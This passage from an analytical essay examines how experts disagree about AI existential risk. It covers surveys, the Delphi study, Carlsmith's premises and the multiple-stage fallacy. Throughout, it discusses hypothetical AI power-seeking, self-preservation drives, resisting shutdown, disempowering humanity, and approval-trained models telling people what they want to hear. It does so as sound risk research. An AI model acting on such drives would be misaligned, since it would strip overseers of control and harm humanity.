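| Every task, when the survey gave a probability and respondents gave a year | 2040 |
| Every task, when the survey gave a year and respondents gave a probability | 2057 |
| Every occupation, all answers combined | 2116 |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of obstacles they wouldn't think of when asked about "every task".

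These effects are large compared with real differences of opinion. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the combined date by 69 years. The events of 2022 and 2023, including the release of ChatGPT, brought it forward by 13 years, and respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did.

The timelines premise is only that APS systems will be feasible to build by 2070. Changing the wording of a survey question about feasibility can move the forecast from likely to unlikely. The combined forecast puts the chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2070 above 50%, but the chance that they will be able to do every job below 50%. APS systems need to outperform people only at some important tasks, so researchers would probably be more confident in Carlsmith's premise than in either of these outcomes.

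The combined forecasts also don't show how much researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half certain of 2100, the average would be the same as if everyone gave each of those two years a 50% chance. Assuming AGI arrives this century, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The range between those dates reflects how unsure the typical expert is, and it could be just as wide if every expert gave the same forecast.

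Another complication is that some of LEAP's questions are about the panel's own future opinions. Its AGI question is about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Panelists also estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported this as a probability, then corrected the wording after critics objected. The difference matters for measuring disagreement because experts who expect very different futures can give the same answer. One might expect a 23% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid, while another is sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will do so.

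### Why did a narrower question get a higher answer?

The AI Impacts survey asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It also asked everyone to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
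|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, assuming the machines exist | 5% | 38% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because the general question includes it. Yet its median estimate was 10%, twice the 5% for the general question, as it had been in 2022. The doubling exaggerates the difference. 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when asked about losing control, compared with 47% when asked the general question. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that gap was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Chance could produce a four-point gap with samples of 661 and 1,321, though the same pattern in two surveys makes a real effect of wording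 more likely. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine.

The question about long-run effects is the only one of the four that assumes the machines exist, which removes most of the doubt about timelines. It also covers extremely bad outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment. Both differences should raise the answers, but fewer people gave 10% or more. Perhaps listing four other outcomes leaves less probability for the worst one. Whatever the reason, we can't estimate the effect of timelines here with the comparison that gave a rough estimate in the persuasion tournament.

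The answers to that question do show that researchers differ widely on the final outcome. About 42% of them gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and 38% gave them a chance of 10% or more. Optimism and pessimism overlap, since nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The spread among the lowest answers is harder to measure. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual form. Grace doubts that answers near the 5% median stand for such tiny numbers, because someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. This is a good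 defence of the median, but Grace also suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and the range ratio and the standard deviation of ln *p* depend heavily on those answers.

### Did the people who responded have unusual views?

Grace's case against serious bias in the median is strong. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Even if the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the corrected median would still be 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

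Non-response could distort the spread more easily than the middle, since people with strong views at both ends could be missing without changing the middle. The team looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that women were about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The women who responded generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so the published spread may be too wide, but only slightly, because women were only about a tenth of either group. The comparison can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar careers.

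Surveys that recruit respondents differently can get very different answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group, roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while 38% of AI Impacts' respondents gave them at least 10%. This gap is larger than any that changes in wording produced among the published researchers.

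### Do researchers disagree most about alignment?

AI Impacts asked respondents about alignment by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

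A researcher could call the problem "much harder" and still give the alignment-difficulty premise a low probability. Another could call it no harder than other problems because they think every problem in AI is hard. Disagreement on this question is therefore weak evidence of how much the same people would disagree about Carlsmith's premise.

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Opinions varied on all eleven, and no more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any of them. The question didn't specify whether anyone intended the AI to seek power, or whether it would do any harm.

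Field's survey allows a more direct comparison, because the same people rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from common objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers. The table shows the statements that most closely match a premise.

| Statement | Agree | Standard deviation | Closest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.32 | Disempowerment |
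| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.31 | Timelines |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 1.18 | Timelines |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 1.07 | Alignment difficulty |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 1.03 | Alignment difficulty |

With about 100 respondents, each standard deviation has an error of somewhat under 0.1, so the difference between 1.32 and 1.03 is probably real, but the 0.01 gap between 1.32 and 1.31 is well within the error. Taken at face value, these experts disagreed more about switching AI off and about timelines than about whether AI would have dangerous drives.

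An answer near the middle of a scale can reflect a moderate view or no view. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument for expecting AI systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. Respondents didn't need to know that argument to form an opinion on an off switch. The statement about AGI being far away also mixes a date with a judgement about priorities, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 could reasonably agree or disagree with it.

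The Delphi study gives the common view more support. For each of 24 risks, its experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. On average they gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes new safety measures, and 9% if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed most on how much probability to give the worst level. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems than about risks with clear precedents, such as cybercrime.

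The study attributes this disagreement to the lack of past cases to start from. If that is right, we should expect just as much disagreement about disempowerment, which also has no precedent, but the study had no separate question on it. The "dangerous capabilities" category also includes harm from misaligned systems, so the two categories aren't separate measurements.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, the mean chance of catastrophe without new measures was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 16.9% to 26.4%. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, which implies that their answers had a standard deviation between 14 and 31 percentage points. They had already been through two rounds of seeing one another's reasons, which would normally bring opinions closer together.

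These figures aren't estimates of Carlsmith's premises. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society, whereas Carlsmith's financial threshold is $1 trillion. The experts also rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so some of the difference in spread between two risks may come from different people rating them.

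### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Experts in Field's "controllable tool" cluster tended to say that AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to expect AI to have drives for self-preservation and to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

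Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. If so, much of the disagreement on alignment difficulty might disappear once everyone had read the same arguments. But worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and those who build a career on that worry will know it best.

The safety researchers in the sample could produce much of the link by themselves, although the published percentages and averages suggest that there were only seven or eight of them. Their average agreement with "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Across the whole sample, disagreeing with that statement had a correlation of 0.23 with knowing the term "instrumental convergence", so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.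 If the safety researchers were two standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else, including them would create a correlation of about 0.2 even if familiarity did not affect opinions within either group.

The same explanation doesn't fully account for the answers about turning AI off. About 25 people knew "scalable oversight" at least fairly well. If eight of them were safety researchers and none of those eight agreed with the statement, about 22% of the other 17 would have agreed. That is still well below 41%, although it represents only about four people.

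Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about powerful technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment was too small to settle much, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, though comparing people's answers before and after the reading helps to detect smaller ones. A few minutes' reading is also a weak substitute for knowing a subject.

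Other evidence suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause. Grace reports that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study knew the arguments well and still rejected them.

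In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about AI risk come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Field's results slightly support this view, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine-learning methods. Each side can point to a subject the other hasn't studied, but neither survey shows that studying it would change many minds.

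### Can these answers be compared with conditional premises?

Field's rating scales allow comparisons between statements in the same survey, but a standard deviation of 1.3 points can't be converted into a spread of probabilities. "Strongly disagree" could mean 20% to one person and 0.1% to another. Those two probabilities are further apart on a logarithmic scale than 20% and 100%, yet both people would give the same answer on a five-point scale.

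Forecasts of dates are easier to use. A researcher who gives a full set of dates and probabilities has also given a probability for 2070, which could serve as an estimate for the timelines premise if the milestone were an APS system. The raw data from the AI Impacts survey would show how far researchers disagree about a stricter version of that premise. Anyone using the data would still need to adjust for the form of the question, which alone moved the typical date by 17 years.

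Researchers' probabilities of extinction limit what they can consistently believe about each premise, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of the numbers in it. Anyone who gives at least a 10% chance to catastrophe through the whole chain of premises must give every premise at least 10%, so two such people can differ by at most a factor of ten on any premise. About half of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. If they were thinking of something like Carlsmith's scenario without its deadline, none of them could consistently hold a view like Thorstad's 0.1% on alignment difficulty. Any larger disagreement must involve someone from the other half, and those researchers were not asked which premise they doubt.

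## Does the answer depend on how the argument is divided?

For Carlsmith's reviewers, the answer depends on how the argument is divided. Disagreement about alignment difficulty can rank above or below disagreement about what happens after deployment, depending on how many premises cover each, even if no reviewer's views change. The division matters much less for the superforecasters, because alignment difficulty explains so little of their disagreement.

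### What happens when a premise is split?

Suppose Dana and Emil answer a questionnaire about two premises, that alignment fails and that people then can't contain the AI. A second questionnaire splits the alignment premise into whether the AI develops unintended goals and whether those goals lead it to seek power.

| Premise | Dana | Emil | Ratio | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two premises* | | | | |
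| Alignment fails | 64% | 4% | 16 | 61% |
| Containment fails | 60% | 10% | 6 | 39% |
| *Three premises* | | | | |
| Unintended goals | 80% | 20% | 4 | 30% |
| Those goals lead to power-seeking | 80% | 20% | 4 | 30% |
| Containment fails | 60% | 10% | 6 | 39% |

Dana's total is 38.4% and Emil's is 0.4% on both questionnaires. But they disagree most about alignment on the shorter questionnaire and about containment on the longer one, which splits alignment into two premises. Merging those two premises would make alignment the largest disagreement again.

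When premises are merged, their shares of the disagreement add up, but the factors by which the odds differ don't multiply. Dana and Emil's odds differ by a factor of 16 on each half of the alignment premise, but by a factor of 43 on the whole premise, whereas multiplying would give 256.

Merging premises can also reduce or remove disagreement. If Dana gave 80% and 20% to the two halves and Emil gave 20% and 80%, both would give 16% to the whole. Merging also narrows the gap between two of the reviewers. Tarsney's answer on high-impact failures is four times Anonymous 1's, but Anonymous 1 is more pessimistic about disempowerment, so their answers for the two premises together are 20% and 9%.

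### What if everything after deployment is one step?

Alignment difficulty was the largest single difference between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. It no longer is if we merge the three post-deployment premises.

| Step | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 |
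| Last three merged | 84% | 11% | 7.4 |

The MTAIR team suggested a version of Carlsmith's argument with this merger. It also combines timelines and incentives into one question about when AGI will arrive, and leaves alignment difficulty as it is. Regrouping the nine complete sets of answers in this way gives:

| Step | Share, all nine | Share, without Thorstad | Log-odds SD, all nine | Log-odds SD, without Thorstad | Interquartile range, all nine |
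|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines and incentives | 10% | 22% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 25 points |
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% | 2.61 | 1.04 | 35 points |
| Post-deployment | 43% | 53% | 2.38 | 1.60 | 33 points |

Without Thorstad's estimates, the post-deployment step accounts for twice as much of the disagreement as alignment difficulty, whereas disempowerment alone had only tied with alignment difficulty. Alignment difficulty is still slightly ahead of the post-deployment step when his estimates are included.

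Merging has the opposite effect on the interquartile range. Disempowerment had the widest range of the six premises, at 50 points, but the merged step ranks just behind alignment difficulty, at 33 points to 35. This is because multiplying three probabilities gives smaller numbers, which differ by fewer percentage points. In relative terms the merged answers still vary more. Their middle half runs from 6.5% to 39.5%, a sixfold difference, while the middle half for alignment difficulty runs from 40% to 75%, less than a twofold difference. The interquartile range therefore keeps Thorstad's extreme answers from affecting the ranking, but the ranking still changes when the list of premises changes.

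The superforecasters' first-round answers are less sensitive to how the argument is divided. Alignment difficulty accounted for only 3% of their disagreement, so it would have the largest share only if the later part of the argument were split into more than thirty equal pieces.

Comparing three merged premises with a single one may seem unfair. Carlsmith's replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggest a test for dividing the argument well. Each premise should be a claim that people can doubt independently, and any common cause behind several answers should be a separate premise. By that test, the case for merging high-impact failures with disempowerment is good, because Aschenbrenner's and Anonymous 1's doubts about them have much the same source. Carlsmith also had some sympathy with Soares's view that few systems could do a trillion dollars of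 damage without being able to kill everyone, and was considering a higher figure for disempowerment. The case for including the catastrophe premise in the merger is weaker, because that premise concerns the value of a future without human control.

### How do the conditions move doubt between premises?

Soares answered two versions of the argument. In the three-step version, the question about alignment difficulty is conditional on APS systems being feasible. In the six-step version, it is also conditional on there being strong incentives to build them. Each cell gives Soares's answer, then Carlsmith's, then the ratio.

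| Step | Three-step version | Six-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 85%, 65% (1.3) | 85%, 65% (1.3) |
| Incentives | — | 100%, 80% (1.25) |
| Alignment difficulty | 95%, 35% (2.7) | 90%, 40% (2.25) |
| High-impact failures | — | 95%, 65% (1.5) |
| Disempowerment | — | 95%, 40% (2.4) |
| Catastrophe | — | 100%, 95% (1.05) |
| All post-deployment premises | 95%, 20% (4.75) | 90%, 25% (3.7) |
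| Total | 77%, 5% (17) | 69%, 5% (13) |

When the argument is divided into six steps, disempowerment and alignment difficulty have the widest spreads of estimates, and the two are almost equal, but in the three-step version the premise about what follows deployment clearly has the widest. Soares's estimate for alignment difficulty fell from 95% in the three-step version to 90% in the six-step version. The six-step version's added condition about incentives can't explain the drop, because he was certain that condition would hold. He chose the six-step figures quickly, to the nearest 5%, and suspected beforehand that the longer list would lower his total.

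Soares also pictured AI that could reason long and deeply enough to design something like lethal nanotechnology, rather than APS systems. He noted that this shifts more of his disagreement with Carlsmith into the alignment step. Someone who assumes that any deployed system is this dangerous has little reason to doubt the later steps, while someone picturing weaker systems can accept that they are misaligned and still expect people to stop them.

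"Alignment is hard" has more than one reading too. Suppose someone holds these beliefs about a world with APS systems:

| Future | Chance | Chance that AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can align APS systems | 30% | 80% |
| Careful developers can, but reckless ones deploy misaligned systems | 40% | 20% |
| Everybody can, and does | 30% | 0% |

If "hard" means that nobody can solve alignment, this person should give alignment difficulty 30% and takeover 80%. If it means that at least one deployed system will be misaligned, the answers become 70% and 46%. Two people with identical beliefs who read "hard" differently would seem to differ by a factor of 2.3 on alignment and 1.7 on takeover. The stricter reading leaves out 8 percentage points of risk, from takeovers in worlds where careful developers succeed.

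Participants at a workshop on the MTAIR model settled on something like the looser reading. They found that it made the later premises hard to estimate, because aligned systems might also exist and help with defence. Several proposed splitting the alignment premise into whether anyone builds misaligned APS systems and how difficult it is to build aligned ones. The split would remove some of the ambiguity, but it would also divide the disagreement about alignment between two premises, which could lower alignment's rank.

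The participants also thought the trillion-dollar damage threshold fit poorly. An AI might gain power through persuasion and economic pressure, or because people lawfully gave it power, without causing a major disaster first. Someone who expects a takeover of this kind could assign a low probability to high-impact failures and still be very worried about the outcome.

### Does survival need many things to go right?

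Like the concerned group in the follow-up study, Soares wants a list of what must go right for humanity to survive. For example, survival until 2070 might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give only a 22.5% chance of survival. These figures are illustrative, not Soares's own estimates.

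Eli Lifland, another reviewer, compares the problem to a strategy board game, where players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. Humanity would need to reach a position where nobody will deploy an AI that takes over. He thinks Carlsmith's questions lead people to imagine one group of systems attempting a takeover, and to forget how many developers could each produce such systems. If stopping them all is very difficult, some premises deserve probabilities close to 100%, but respondents may avoid such numbers because they sound overconfident.

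Carlsmith replied to Lifland that aiming for a good future brings in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and other existential risks. He replied to Soares that everything depends on whether survival requires all three conditions, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it is easy. The MTAIR team adds that requiring a clear route to lasting safety excludes the possibility of muddling through, as humanity has done with earlier threats.

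The history of muddling through is reassuring only if people can recover from a mistake. The survival list is the better guide if one misaligned system can permanently end human control, because every developer then has to get alignment right. But it overstates what survival requires if people can usually regain control. The choice between the lists therefore depends on a view about disempowerment, which is itself one of the disputed premises.

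A survival list also changes whose answers look extreme. Tarsney's and Thorstad's estimates of catastrophe, 3.5% and 0.00002%, differ by a factor of 175,000, but their implied chances of survival are 96.5% and almost 100%. Kokotajlo's implied chance of survival is 35%, and Soares's is below 23%. On a logarithmic scale, the most pessimistic reviewers would account for most of the spread in survival estimates, and Thorstad's would add very little.

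Using Soares's list would also change the premises. Its condition of "at least 20 years to prepare" would make differences over the arrival date matter even among people who all expect APS systems before 2070. The list also omits recovery after a failure. Aschenbrenner expects people to correct misaligned systems, so he could agree with Soares about all three conditions but deny that survival requires them. A ranking based on the list would miss his main disagreement.

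Carlsmith suggested an even shorter alternative, which depends only on whether AGI will arrive by 2070 and whether the pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, are right about what would follow. This version has no separate premise about alignment, so all the disagreement would be about timelines and how far to trust one group of researchers.

### What does the multiple-stage fallacy do to the spread?

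Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look unlikely by listing many stages and multiplying middling probabilities. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets implied 74%.

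Yudkowsky describes three mistakes:

- People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
- They forget that the outcome could happen without some of the stages.
- They avoid answers near 0% or 100%, so a longer list produces a lower total.

If every stage is given a probability of 50%, an argument with three stages yields 12.5% and one with six yields 1.6%. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Even near-certain stages lower the result. A commenter on Carlsmith's collection of reviews pointed out that adding ten irrelevant conditions at 99% each, such as the universe not collapsing first, would cut an estimate by about a tenth.

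Multiplying the answers is correct if they are properly conditional. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in a forecasting tournament added that its best forecasters used the method all the time. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) defends calling the method a fallacy but finds no good evidence that it gives low answers in practice. The paper attributes the problem mainly to the first mistake, because one general belief, such as that technology advances in sudden jumps, can affect several answers at once.

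The third mistake matters for the ranking of premises because, like a general distrust of theory, it can turn one difference in attitude into a disagreement about every premise. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of Carlsmith's six premises and another gives 60%. Their totals are 53% and 4.7%, an elevenfold gap, though they differ by a factor of only 1.5 on each premise. The post-deployment premises would account for half of the disagreement and alignment difficulty for a sixth, merely because the argument has three post-deployment premises and only one about alignment difficulty.

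The reviewers other than Thorstad come fairly close to this pattern, with 53% for the post-deployment premises and 25% for alignment difficulty. Most of the post-deployment premises' apparent lead could therefore come from there being three of them, while alignment difficulty has more than an average premise's share. Carlsmith's explanation of his disagreement with Soares also fits. He thought he was somewhat more optimistic about many things, including timelines, the ease of alignment and the competence of governments, and that the differences added up. The superforecasters don't fit, because the post-deployment premises account for nearly all of the disagreement in their case, and an even split across the six premises would give those three only half.

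The first mistake would especially widen the spread of estimates for the later premises. Even if everyone agreed beforehand, people who don't revise their view of AI after imagining a trillion-dollar disaster will give disempowerment a much lower probability than people who do.

### Where do the two sides part over an estimate of 2.6%?

A 2026 exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raised many of these problems again. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had estimated in a review of the book that misaligned AI has a 2.6% chance of killing or disempowering everyone. He listed five things that could prevent this, considering each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

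| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 1.1 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 3.3 |
| Better alignment methods work in time | 70% | 3.3 |
| An alarming failure leads to a shutdown | 60% | 2.5 |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 1.25 |

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and answered that his figures were explicitly conditional. But Harms pointed out that the step about better alignment methods assumes reinforcement learning has already failed, while Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for expecting those methods to work included more reinforcement learning. Harms would merge the two alignment steps, each given a 70% chance of success,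 into one with a 91% chance. This leaves the total risk estimate unchanged but makes it easier to see how confident the claim is. If the second 70% only repeats the first, the combined chance of success is 70% and the total risk rises from 2.6% to 8.6%.

Harms treated the shutdown step in the opposite way, by splitting it into five. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, a successful shutdown has a 33% chance instead of 60%, which would raise the original total to 4.4%. Harms is making survival look unlikely with the method he criticises, though he was partly using the blogger's own arithmetic against him. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a second posting of Harms's essay, objected that if catastrophe needs several things to go wrong,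 any one of them going right is enough to prevent it.

Harms would prefer to divide the argument into two questions: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. He would count a ban after an alarming failure under the first. The blogger's 60% can't be used there unchanged, because it applies only if alignment has already failed. The chance of an alarming failure and a ban should be lower before anyone knows whether alignment will fail.

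Harms said his most central disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog was about whether current AIs are aligned, although he called the shutdown step the weakest part of the review. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that models like Claude are already aligned, while Harms thinks no existing AI is and that they seem friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. Harms also doubts that training on human approval could produce real alignment, since it rewards telling people what they want to hear. He argues that an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

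Harms gives no probabilities for the five steps, so there are no ratios to compare. But if he thought none of the five would help, the two alignment steps would account for 66% of the gap on a log scale and the shutdown step for 25%. Merging the alignment steps or splitting the shutdown step doesn't change these shares, as long as the totals stay the same. The common view about misalignment holds in this exchange.
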